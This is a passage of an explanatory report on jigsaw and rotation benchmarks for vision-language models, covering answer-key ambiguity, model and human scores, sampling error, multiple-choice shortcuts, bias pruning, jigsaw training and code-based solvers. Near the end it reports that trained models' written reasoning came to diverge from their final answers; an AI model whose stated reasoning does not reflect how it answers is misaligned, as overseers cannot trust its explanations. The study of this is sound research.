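If many questions had several valid answers, people would often give one that the answer key doesn't accept. Human accuracy therefore gives a rough limit on how many questions are ambiguous. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, people answered correctly for 207 of 220 photographs (94.09%) on Order Generation.

If all 13 errors came from photographs with two equally good orders, there would be about 26 such photographs, or 12% of the total, because people would guess right on about half of them. The true share is probably lower. In the multiple-choice version, the swapped order is rarely among the options, so 26 ambiguous photographs should cause fewer than two errors. People made five, so at least some of those were ordinary mistakes.

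People scored 100% on the hard version of Missing Piece Selection, so choosing distractors that resemble the missing piece doesn't seem to have made the questions ambiguous. They scored 91.36% on the hard version of Piece Localization, where each piece is only a ninth of the photograph, so more of those questions could be ambiguous.

These limits apply only to the filtered photographs in Jigsaw-Puzzles. They say little about JigShape, whose main results include no human scores.

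Accuracy alone can't distinguish an ambiguous question from a difficult one, but the pattern of errors can help if several people answer the same question. An even split between two orders probably means the question is ambiguous, while scattered answers suggest it is difficult.

Niu and colleagues did something similar when they asked three people to judge all four orientations of each doubtful photograph. A photo of a mountain reflected in a still lake might look equally natural either way up. If the evaluators guessed separately for each orientation, at least two of the three would make a mistake 99% of the time, and the photograph would be rejected. But if each of them decided which half was the reflection and stuck with that, the photograph would be kept half the time.

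### Accepting every valid answer

Another approach is to allow several right answers and accept any of them. Pan, Li and Tang (2026) do this in *ComplexityWorld*, a test with 390 problems about planning routes, coloring maps, packing shapes and similar tasks. A program creates a problem with known rules, solves it once to make sure a solution exists, and draws it as an image. It then checks the model's answer against the rules instead of comparing it with the stored solution. For example, if a map needs three colors to keep neighboring regions different, it has at least six solutions, because swapping the colors in one solution gives another.

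To test the checkers, Pan and colleagues made 596 altered versions of stored solutions. The checkers rejected all 301 answers with a wrong format or name. They also rejected 288 of the 295 answers with a changed decision and accepted the other seven, which turned out to be valid alternatives. An ordinary answer key would have marked those seven wrong. Pan and colleagues note that the problem generators and the checkers share some code, so an error there could affect both.

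ComplexityWorld draws its own images, so it has a complete list of rules for each problem. For a jigsaw made from a photograph, a program can easily check whether the edges fit, and JigShape already reports how many neighboring pieces fit together by shape. But accepting every arrangement that fits would mean accepting millions of scrambled pictures.

A simple alternative would be to assemble the model's answer and compare it with the original photograph, pixel by pixel. The checker would accept an answer that swapped two pieces of cloudless sky, since the picture would hardly change, but reject one that swapped the boat and the dune, which would change it a great deal. The builder would have to choose how much difference to allow, and with a generous limit the checker might accept real mistakes in a dark or foggy photograph.

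The same idea works for Anomaly Detection. A program could apply each of the nine possible answers to the original photograph and accept every answer that reproduces the image the model received. It would then have to recalculate the chance level for each item, because random guessing succeeds more often when several answers count. For the beach photo in Order Generation, for example, the chance level rises from 1 in 24 to 2 in 24.

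Comparing pictures doesn't show whether a question about a tabletop photographed from above has exactly one right answer. Turning the photograph by 90 degrees changes almost every pixel, but both versions are equally believable. The builder has to leave such photographs out, just as CLEVR's generator rejects ill-posed questions and Neuhaus and Hein removed ambiguous questions from POPE.

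## How well do models do on these tests?

In 2025, Lyu and colleagues tested 24 models on Jigsaw-Puzzles without training them on its tasks. The models answered items made from all 1,100 photographs. Three people did the same tasks on 220 of those photographs, without the internet or other tools.

The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 77.14% on the full set. On the 220 photographs it scored 75.78%, about 20 points below the people:

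| Setting | Gemini-2.5-Pro, all 1,100 | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 220 | People, 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing Piece Selection, easy | 99.91% | 100.00% | 99.55% |
| Missing Piece Selection, hard | 97.18% | 96.36% | 100.00% |
| Piece Localization, easy | 78.82% | 77.73% | 95.45% |
| Piece Localization, hard | 61.09% | 56.82% | 91.36% |
| Connection Verification | 59.36% | 57.27% | 93.18% |
| Anomaly Detection | 70.00% | 71.36% | 97.27% |
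| Order Restoration | 73.64% | 70.91% | 97.73% |
| **Overall** | **77.14%** | **75.78%** | **96.36%** |
| Order Generation (not in the overall score) | | 30.00% | 94.09% |

On average, even the strongest models score more than 20 points below people. Lyu and colleagues write that this gap holds "across all tasks", but on the easy version of Missing Piece Selection, Gemini-2.5-Pro got all 220 items right and the human participants missed one. Among the seven settings that count toward the overall score, the gap is widest on Connection Verification, at 36 points. Ambiguous items can't explain much of that gap, because the participants saw the same pairs of quarters and still scored 93.18%.

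Connection Verification was harder for Gemini-2.5-Pro than Order Restoration. This is surprising because Lyu and colleagues designed Order Restoration as the most complex task, combining the abilities that the others test separately. But Order Restoration also shows the model all four quarters of the image instead of two, and its answer options help as well.

Order Generation gives no answer options, and the best score of any model was Gemini-2.5-Pro's 30.00%. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) also reports a low score on its own 2×2 puzzles. Before any training on puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 9.5% of them, compared with about 4% for guessing the whole order at random.

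### The other 23 models

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking came second with 72.42%. The best model with openly available weights was InternVL3-78B, with 68.79%. Aya-Vision-8B scored lowest, with 28.99%, slightly below chance (30.21%). Its lowest score was 12.91%, on Anomaly Detection. It may have reported a change in every photograph, which would make it wrong on all the unaltered ones.

Larger models generally did better. InternVL3 rose from 57.00% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 68.79% with 78 billion.

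The benefit of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, is less clear. Lyu and colleagues say that these models consistently scored higher overall than their ordinary versions, but their own results include an exception:

| Ordinary version → reasoning version | Overall | Order Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash → Gemini-2.5-Flash-Thinking | 65.86% → 72.42% | 34.45% → 64.82% |
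| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct → Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 42.04% → 44.43% | 32.82% → 20.36% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B → QVQ-72B-Preview | 54.75% → 49.14% | 33.55% → 34.64% |

About two thirds of Gemini's overall gain came from Order Restoration alone. On Anomaly Detection, its reasoning version did five points worse.

### How precise are the scores?

If Lyu and colleagues had picked a different 1,100 photographs of the same kind, every score would have come out slightly different. This is called sampling error. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items, the true value is within this margin about 95% of the time:

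$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about ±2.5 points for a score of 77% on 1,100 items and about ±6 points for a score of 30% on 220 items. The 64-point gap between Gemini-2.5-Pro and people on Order Generation is therefore far too large to be explained by which photographs happened to be in the subset.

The overall score is more precise than the first of these figures suggests, because it averages seven settings. If mistakes in one setting are unrelated to mistakes in the others, the margin for Gemini-2.5-Pro's 77.14% is only ±0.9 points. If the model tends to make mistakes on the same photographs in every setting, the margin could be as large as ±2.1 points. Either way, its lead of almost five points over the runner-up is real. Gemini-2.5-Flash (65.86%) and Claude-3.7-Sonnet (64.88%) were only one point apart, and their order might have been reversed with different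 photographs.

Another problem with the human scores is that they come from only three people, and Lyu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the answers. Every human score matches a whole number of photographs out of 220, such as 207 for Order Generation. If each score were an average of three people's separate results, most should have fallen between whole numbers. So there was probably one answer per photograph, either because the three people divided up the photographs or because they took a majority vote.

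A majority vote would make people look more accurate than they are individually. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right 97.2% of the time.

### JigShape in July 2026

Li and colleagues published results for newer models in July 2026. They gave each model 250 puzzles per grid size and left out the 16×16 puzzles because the models were already failing at 12×12. None of these models had special training on the puzzles. Two other models, which had that training, placed over 97% of the pieces correctly on 4×4 puzzles.

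| Model | 4×4, pieces correct | 4×4, puzzles solved | 8×8, pieces correct | 12×12, pieces correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.65% | 26.40% | 4.37% | 0.67% |
| Grok-4.2-reasoning | 11.97% | 0% | 1.66% | 0.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.50% | 0% | 1.38% | 0.38% |
| Grok-4.2 (non-reasoning) | 6.90% | 0% | 1.54% | 0.64% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.75% | 0% | 1.57% | 0.52% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 6.62% | 0% | 1.57% | 0.69% |
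| Random guessing | 6.25% | 0% | 1.56% | 0.69% |

GPT-5.5 was far ahead on the 4×4 puzzles. It solved 66 of the 250 completely, and on the other 184 it placed 59% of the pieces correctly on average. The margin of error for the share of puzzles solved is about ±5.5 percentage points. The margin for the share of pieces placed correctly could be just as large, even with 4,000 pieces, because pieces in the same puzzle aren't independent. A piece in the wrong place takes the place of another.

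Li and colleagues say that GPT-5.5 was the only one of these models to beat chance on the 4×4 puzzles. Their table contradicts this. A random arrangement puts one piece in the right place on average, with a standard deviation of one piece, whatever the size of the puzzle. Over 250 puzzles of 16 pieces, the score from guessing therefore has a margin of

$$\pm 1.96 \times \frac{1}{16\sqrt{250}} \approx \pm 0.8 \text{ points}$$

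around 6.25%. Grok-4.2-reasoning's 11.97% and Claude Opus 4.8's 8.50% are both well outside this range, while the other three models are within it. Still, Grok placed only about two of the 16 pieces correctly where guessing would place one, and it never solved a puzzle.

The same correction applies to the 8×8 puzzles, where Li and colleagues call GPT-5.5's score near-random. Its score of 4.37% is almost three times the chance level, and the margin for guessing is only ±0.2 points. GPT-5.5 also put 10.58% of neighboring pieces next to each other, compared with 5.56% for guessing. But it placed fewer than three of the 64 pieces correctly on average, and getting only the four corners right would score 6.25%.

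On the 12×12 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4-mini scored clearly below chance, probably because some of their replies were incomplete or unreadable and earned no credit. Each reply has to list positions for 144 pieces, so these two scores partly measure whether a model can write out a long list.

### Upright, upside down and sideways

RotBench, from 2025, has a simpler task, but models made a very consistent kind of mistake on it. Niu and colleagues report these accuracies on the smaller set of 50 photographs, with angles measured counterclockwise:

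| | Upright | 90° | Upside down | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 23% | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

With only 50 photographs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of ±14 points, which is too wide to rank GPT-5, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro on sideways photographs, but all three show the same pattern. GPT-4o also showed it on the main set of 300 photographs, where it scored 99% on upright copies, 93% on upside-down ones, 69% on those rotated 90° and 19% on those rotated 270°.

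GPT-5's scores on the two kinds of sideways photograph average 50%. A model that always identified a photograph as sideways but guessed at random which way it had been turned would score the same. The averages for o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are between 41% and 47%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 differ from GPT-5 mainly in choosing one direction more often than the other.

Niu and colleagues also showed models sideways copies of the 300 photographs and asked only which way each had been turned. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B usually answered "counterclockwise" whichever way the photograph was turned, giving that answer for 270 of the 300 counterclockwise copies and 277 of the 300 clockwise copies. GPT-4o had a similar bias. GPT-5 did better on this question but still confused the two directions when it had to choose among all four orientations.

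Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes raised accuracy on some images but lowered it on others. GPT-4.1 improved from 63% to 88% on 90° copies but fell from 19% to 3% on 270° copies.

A voting method worked better. A program makes four copies of the photograph, turned by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The model estimates separately how far each copy is turned. The program then subtracts the extra turn from each answer and picks the most common result.

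Whatever the photograph's original orientation, one of the four rotated copies is upright and one is upside down. GPT-4o usually recognizes both, which gives two votes for the right answer. It also tends to answer "90°" for anything sideways, which is right for one of the other two copies and adds a third vote. Its average accuracy rose from 64.5% to 85%. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B improved less, from 42.5% to 53.5%, because it rarely recognized upside-down photographs. The method needs four answers per item and only works if the program is given the possible angles.

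Image classifiers trained specifically to detect orientation do much better. *Which Way Is Up?* (November 2026) tested two of them. They turned 95% to 100% of rotated photographs upright, but also wrongly turned 3% to 5% of upright ones. The photographs were different from RotBench's, but the results suggest that ordinary photographs contain enough information to tell left turns from right turns, and that the models Niu and colleagues tested weren't using it.

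### What have the newest models scored?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published scores for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 on Jigsaw-Puzzles, JigShape or RotBench. The published scores for Jigsaw-Puzzles and RotBench are more than a year old, and those for JigShape are from before GPT-6. Results on related tests give some idea of how much has changed since then.

A developer's undated web page, *Benchmark Results*, covers models that came between the two generations. GPT-5.2 solved 95% of 3×3 jigsaws, 40% of 4×4 and none of the 5×5. Gemini 3 Pro solved 85%, 25% and 10%. The models had a lot of help, since they could see the finished picture, were told how many pieces were in the right place, and had up to 20 turns to move pieces. There were only 20 images, so Gemini's apparent lead on 5×5 jigsaws is only two puzzles.

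In October 2026, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, tested newer models on puzzles that a program draws from scratch. In the one closest to Missing Piece Selection, the image has several holes, and the model has to work out which piece fills each hole and how far to turn it. Another task asks which figures show a pattern after particular rotations. Each task has a standard set and a second set with more complex puzzles or changes in how the program draws them:

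| Model | Jigsaw, standard | Jigsaw, second set | Rotation, standard | Rotation, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 71.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100.0% | 65.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.7% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Each score is based on about 60 items, so the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on the second jigsaw set could easily be chance. Claude Opus 5.5's drop from 51.7% to zero is too large to put down to chance. All three models used their highest reasoning settings.

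A broader comparison also suggests that the 2025 scores are out of date. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 28, 2026) tested six models on 55 existing benchmarks, but not on any of the three photograph tests described here. On two-dimensional spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, about the same as people (95.8%). The other five models scored between 79.3% (Claude Fable 5) and 89.1% (Qwen 3.8-Max).

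GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably score well above Gemini-2.5-Pro's 77.14% on Jigsaw-Puzzles. Its score on the larger JigShape puzzles is harder to guess, because GPT-5.5 scored so low on them and because results on the second jigsaw set in *AdaLoop* show that accuracy can still fall quickly as puzzles change.

It is also hard to predict how well models will do on sideways photographs. The closest recent evidence is *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026), which is about objects that turn within a scene. Nine open models scored 84.2% at telling whether an object had turned. They scored only 37.1% at judging the size of the turn against a threshold of 90 degrees, barely above the chance level of 33.3%, while people scored 93.3%. Commercial models did better on both questions but had the same weakness. At least in those models, noticing a turn and working out its direction or size still seem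 to be separate abilities.

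## Can a model score well without the reasoning the test is meant to require?

A multiple-choice test gives credit for the right letter, however the model chose it. In Order Restoration, the model must put four shuffled quarters of a photograph back in order, but ruling out the wrong orders can be much easier than working out the right one.

### What one piece is worth

Suppose a solver can tell only which quarter belongs at the top left. In the photo of the village square, that quarter was image 3, the church tower. The solver crosses out every option that doesn't begin with 3 and guesses among the rest.

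Six of the 24 possible orders begin with 3. One of them is correct, so five of the 23 wrong orders would survive the crossing-out. The program draws three distractors at random from the 23, which it can do in 1,771 ways:

| Distractors that begin with 3 | Ways to draw them | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 816 | 1 |
| One | 765 | 1/2 |
| Two | 180 | 1/3 |
| Three | 10 | 1/4 |

The solver's expected accuracy is therefore

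$$\frac{816 + 765/2 + 180/3 + 10/4}{1771} \approx 0.712$$

When the test offers options, knowing where one of the four pieces goes is enough to score 71%. In Order Generation, which has no options, a model with the same knowledge must guess among six possible orders and would score 17%. A model that knows only which two pieces form the top row, perhaps because they show sky, would score 82% with options and 25% without them.

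On the same 220 photographs, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 70.91% with options and 30.00% without. The first score is almost exactly what the one-piece solver would get, but that doesn't prove that Gemini worked this way, because many other combinations of identifying pieces and guessing would also give about 71%. Gemini's score without options is well above the one-piece solver's 17%, so on some photographs it must have identified more than the top-left piece.

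The two scores show that Gemini did not simply solve some puzzles completely and guess blindly on the rest. If it had, it would have needed to solve about 27% of the puzzles to reach 30.00% without options, and it would then have scored about 45% with options. Its actual score with options was 26 points higher, and the options must account for that difference in some way.

A model can score well without the required reasoning by eliminating options, or by using them to catch its own mistakes. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, Gemini's first answer was not among the options, so it went back to the images and corrected itself. This is closer to real puzzle-solving than elimination is, but a model can't do it when there are no options to check against.

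Answer options don't help a model that can't tell where even one piece belongs. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 32.27% on these photographs when given options. If it had reliably identified the top-left quarter and used that to eliminate options, it would have reached 71%.

### Distractors that give the answer away

An obvious remedy is to make the distractors more like the correct order, for example by swapping just two images in each. If the correct order is [3, 1, 4, 2], the options might be:

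- A: [1, 3, 4, 2]
- B: [3, 1, 2, 4]
- C: [3, 1, 4, 2]
- D: [4, 1, 3, 2]

Option C differs from each of the other options in two places, while the others differ from one another in three or four. A model that used this pattern could pick C, the correct answer, without looking at the photograph, and the same method would work on every item.

Distractors drawn at random from all the wrong orders don't have this problem, because nothing in the text distinguishes the correct order. A builder could also draw the distractors at random from the five wrong orders that begin with the same image as the correct one. The options would then reveal the top-left piece, but that wouldn't help the model choose among them.

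### Training on the test without the images

The usual check for clues in the text is a blind test, in which a model gets the questions without the images. It measures what the model can already answer without them, but not what a model could learn to answer from patterns in the test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called the Test-set Stress-Test for finding those patterns.

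Researchers divide a test's questions at random into five groups. They train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and recorded answers of four groups, without any images, and then have it answer the fifth. They do this for each group in turn, so every question gets an answer from a model that didn't train on it. The difference between this score and the same model's score before training shows how much it learned from the other questions.

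For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. Numerical answers earn partial credit for being close. These are some of the results:

| Test | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 |
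| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

The two tests with the largest gains are the ones that use templates. CV-Bench takes labeled images from established collections such as COCO and asks about the number, position and distance of objects. In its questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear, and bookcases in none of 42. Even if every recorded answer is correct, a model that has learned to pick books will get 94% of the book questions right without seeing a photograph.

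The exact gain on CV-Bench is uncertain, since it varied between about 13 and 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the training or regrouped the questions. Before training, the model answered many questions with a word instead of a letter. Counting those answers as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would come only from the model learning the answer format.

VSI-Bench consists of questions about videos of indoor scenes. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Other questions are about the length of an object, and some kinds of object hardly vary in size. The dishwashers, for example, average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can usually give a close answer by guessing the average, without using the video.

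An ordinary blind test isn't enough because it can miss differences between benchmarks that appear only after training. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar, whose questions were chosen to require the image, and about the same, 25.5%, on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench. After training, it gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

MMMU, a collection of exam-style questions, has the opposite problem. The model gained almost nothing from training, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, probably by using subject knowledge from its earlier training. Rebalancing the answers would not prevent this.

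The method takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions on one high-end graphics processor. The language model trains on recorded answers that a model under test should never see, so its scores should be read as warnings about the test rather than as results an ordinary model would get. The method also misses any shortcut that involves the images.

This last limitation matters a great deal for jigsaws, because the tasks in Jigsaw-Puzzles should pass the stress test easily even if the pieces themselves contain shortcuts. In Order Restoration, for example, the wording never changes and the program chooses the order at random, so a text-only model has nothing to learn. The likely exception is Anomaly Detection, where a model that always reports an unchanged photograph would probably score about 50%.

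### Removing the predictable questions

Once the stress test has scored how predictable each question is, a builder can delete the most predictable ones. Brown and colleagues' procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, removes a batch of these, then repeats the stress test on the rest because each deletion changes the patterns. For example, if a builder deletes many counting questions with the answer "2", "3" might become the best guess.

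The procedure stops after a set number of deletions, or earlier if no remaining question is too predictable. GQA also deleted questions, but only to even out how often each answer occurred within a group. A trained model can find patterns that nobody thought to group by, such as the one with the books.

Deleting questions changes a model's score even if the choice of questions is arbitrary, so Brown and colleagues compared pruning with deleting the same number at random. They used a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, that had trained on similar questions, and measured the gap between its scores with and without the video. A wider gap means that watching the video makes more of a difference:

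| Questions removed from VSI-Bench | Share removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Most predictable, ranked separately for multiple-choice and numerical questions | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Most predictable within each type of question | 54.0% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Those caught by hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 |
| Random | 19.5% or 54.0% | 12.2 to 12.4 |

Pruning by type beat random removal by about two points, and the lighter version had almost no effect. The hand-written filters did best. They use simple statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind.

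Brown and colleagues used these filters, not the automatic procedure, to make the version they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased. On this version, the trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The filters removed a good part of the shortcut but not all of it, because training still raised the score without the video by 11.7 points on the remaining questions.

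To get this improvement, Brown and colleagues removed 2,768 questions, which left 2,362 and changed the mix of topics. Medium-difficulty questions about relative direction fell from 378 to 54, while easy ones fell only from 217 to 212. Because a model's overall scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, they offer the new version as a separate test instead of a replacement.

The filters also didn't help equally with every model. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, another video model, but shrank by half a point for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Deleting typical objects may also create a new pattern, since a model could learn that the remaining objects tend to be unusually large or small. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat the stress test on the finished set, though they recommend doing so.

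Which questions count as bad also depends on the detector. Brown and colleagues built a second, simpler detector that uses features such as an object's average size. Of the 200 questions that the language model would remove first, only 68 were among the first 1,000 for the simpler detector, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The detectors ranked questions by slightly different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

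### Practicing on the generator's output

Keeping the answers secret doesn't protect a generated test if the generator is public, because anyone can run it on other pictures and train a model on the results. Before the pruning experiment, LLaVA-Video-7B was trained in this way on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but came from other scenes. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so it could have gained almost as much by learning the answer patterns alone.

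JigShape allows the same experiment on photographs. Li and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-12B, on 6,500 of its interlocking puzzles, including 3,000 with a 4×4 grid. They then gave them 4×4 puzzles made from other photographs, both with interlocking pieces and with straight cuts:

| Model | Pieces correct, interlocking | Pieces correct, straight cuts | Puzzles solved, interlocking | Puzzles solved, straight cuts |
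|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 97.28% | 10.00% | 90.80% | 0% |
| Gemma3-12B, trained | 97.82% | 13.78% | 89.20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, untrained | 69.65% | 23.90% | 26.40% | 0.40% |
| Random guessing | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

The trained models fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. GPT-5.5 did worse than the trained models on interlocking pieces but better on straight cuts.

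Li and colleagues conclude that the trained models rely mainly on the shapes and make little use of the picture. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because all the training puzzles had interlocking pieces. Plain rectangles were unfamiliar, and a model can fail on an unfamiliar format even if it has the skill to solve the puzzle. Straight cuts also make every edge flat, which removes the clue from the border.

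The shapes can't fully explain the high scores either. In about 59% of random 4×4 layouts, at least two pieces have the same shape and could trade places. A solver that ignored the picture would have at best an even chance of placing those pieces correctly, so it could solve at most about 70% of the puzzles. The trained models solved about 90%, so they must have used the picture at least to tell such pieces apart.

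GPT-5.5's results are a fairer measure of how much the piece shapes help, because it was not trained on either format. Its score fell 46 points without the shapes. A solver that used only the flat outer edges would drop 50 points, from 56% to 6.25%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have gotten much of its score by sorting the pieces into corners, sides and interior, as the prompt recommends, but these scores can't show whether it did.

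On large puzzles, the trained models often failed to use even the easiest clue, the flat edges. Whatever rule Gemma3-12B had learned on small puzzles stopped working on 12×12 puzzles, where the model put only 39.70% of corner pieces in the right place. It placed 4.57% of all pieces correctly, less than the 6.25% that a solver using only the flat edges would average.

### Does jigsaw practice improve anything else?

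If jigsaws taught a model only tricks for solving jigsaws, practice would not make it better at other visual tasks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*. They cut 118,000 COCO photographs along straight lines into 3×3 grids and trained the model on the puzzles by reinforcement learning. The model tried each puzzle 16 times, a program scored the attempts, and the training made the better ones more likely.

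A completely correct order earns 1 point. A partly correct one earns 0.2 times the share of pieces in the right place. An answer that isn't a valid order, such as one that repeats the same number nine times, earns nothing, because otherwise the model could get partial credit without solving anything. Without partial credit, the model never learned the task, because correct answers were too rare at first.

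Wu and colleagues then gave the model 13 image tests that don't involve jigsaws, and its scores rose on all of them, by between 1.1 and 6.1 points. They also trained a copy by supervised fine-tuning, which means showing it the correct orders and training it to reproduce them. These are four of the 13 results:

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
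|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, basic visual patterns | 54.66% | 60.66% | 56.00% |
| DA-2K, depth | 54.45% | 60.35% | 61.46% |
| MMBench, general | 83.33% | 84.45% | 83.67% |
| LISA-Grounding, locating objects | 71.89% | 74.54% | 66.59% |

MMVP has only 300 questions, so its gain amounts to 18 more correct answers and could partly be luck. The rise in all 13 scores is more convincing. If the training had no effect and each score were equally likely to go up or down, all 13 would rise only about once in 8,000 tries.

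The supervised copy improved less on most tests and got worse at locating objects. JigShape's trained models also had supervised training, which may be one reason they did so badly on straight cuts. Li and colleagues didn't report how those models did on other visual tests.

*Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results, starting with the easiest possible jigsaw, a photograph cut into two pieces. The model has to tell which piece was on the left or on top. GPT-4.1 got 54.10% right, where guessing would give 50%. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 49.40% to 97.80%.

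The skill hardly carried over to larger puzzles. When the same model saw two pieces of a 2×2 puzzle and had to choose among eight directions, it scored 15.80% before the training and 15.20% after it, close to the chance level of 12.5%. It improved to 61.70% on strips of three pieces but was still near chance on strips of four.

The trained model's gains on four other visual tests, including CV-Bench, depended on how it had to answer. Training raised its average from 65.60% to 72.03% when Wang and colleagues prompted it to reason in writing first, but only from 79.98% to 80.10% when they prompted it to answer directly. The trained model with written reasoning still did worse than the untrained model without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the improvement is superficial, because the models learned to disregard their own written reasoning.

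Researchers used GPT-4.1 to compare the written reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with its final answers at several points in training. As the answers became more accurate, the reasoning matched them less. A written explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model solved a jigsaw.

Smaller models gained more when answering directly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 69.59% to 73.18%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 69.48%. InternVL2.5-2B gained ten points on average, but most of that gain came from one counting test.

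Puzzle size may explain why Wu and colleagues saw broader gains. Their 3×3 puzzles helped more than their 2×2 puzzles. A model may be able to solve a two-piece puzzle by doing little more than comparing the colors along one cut, but with nine pieces it benefits more from using what each piece shows.

Both studies suggest that practicing on straight-cut jigsaws can improve skills used in other tasks, at least in small models and by a few points. But the studies examine what a model learns from practice. A model that hasn't practiced on the puzzles could still score well by elimination or by matching colors.

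### Solving the puzzle with a program

A model that can run code doesn't need to look at the pieces at all. It can write a program that compares the pixels along their edges. Suppose $R_i(y)$ is the brightness of the last pixel in row $y$ of piece $i$, and $L_j(y)$ is the brightness of the first pixel in row $y$ of piece $j$. If piece $j$ stands directly to the right of piece $i$, the mismatch along the cut is

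$$D(i,j) = \sum_y \left| R_i(y) - L_j(y) \right|$$

The program calculates this for every pair of pieces, and does the same for top and bottom edges. A 2×2 puzzle has four cuts, so the program adds up four mismatches for each of the 24 orders and picks the order with the lowest total. In the photo of the village square, the correct order would probably have the lowest total because the church walls and the branches of the tree continue across the cuts.

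A 3×3 puzzle has 362,880 possible orders, few enough for a computer to check one by one. A 6×6 puzzle has about 4 × 10⁴¹, which is too many to check, so a program has to build up the picture from the best-matching pairs of pieces or use another shortcut. Li and colleagues point out that conventional programs of this kind can solve jigsaws with thousands of pieces.

In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write such programs. They made 30 kinds of task, mostly from COCO photographs, and gave the models a Python interpreter without any ready-made image tools. One task is a straight-cut jigsaw with 9 to 36 numbered pieces, and an answer counts only if the entire order is correct.

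In some runs, the model also had notes that it had written earlier. To produce them, it studied its failed programs on practice puzzles, tried out repairs against the known answers, and wrote down what worked. The notes could hold at most six procedures of 250 words each. These are the scores on 100 new jigsaws, and the averages over all 30 tasks:

| Model | Jigsaws, no code | Jigsaws, code | Jigsaws, code and notes | All tasks, no code | All tasks, code | All tasks, code and notes |
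|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 22% | 33% | 14.4% | 32.6% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 1% | 0% | 13% | 25.0% | 43.0% | 66.6% |

Code helped a lot overall, but GPT-5.6-luna solved no jigsaws with code until it had notes. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues turned off its internal reasoning in the runs with code. They also allowed every model at most five steps per puzzle. Since conventional programs can solve much larger jigsaws, the low scores reflect how hard it was for these models to write a working solver under those limits. A model that had more time or was better at programming could do much better on the same puzzles.

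In an easier task, a program shifted a photograph sideways and vertically, with pixels that left one side reappearing on the opposite side, and the model had to find the size of the shift. The two models scored 44% and 81% without notes, and both scored 100% with them. Once a model has a reliable procedure, more items of the same kind mostly test whether it can repeat that procedure.

Yang and colleagues argue that in such tasks "the program itself becomes the reasoning". This is reasonable, because choosing an algorithm and debugging it takes thought, but that thought is about pixels and arrays rather than what the photograph shows. Lyu and colleagues designed Jigsaw-Puzzles to measure how models perceive a scene, understand its structure and reason about it. A model that solved it with code would demonstrate a useful but different skill, writing a jigsaw solver.

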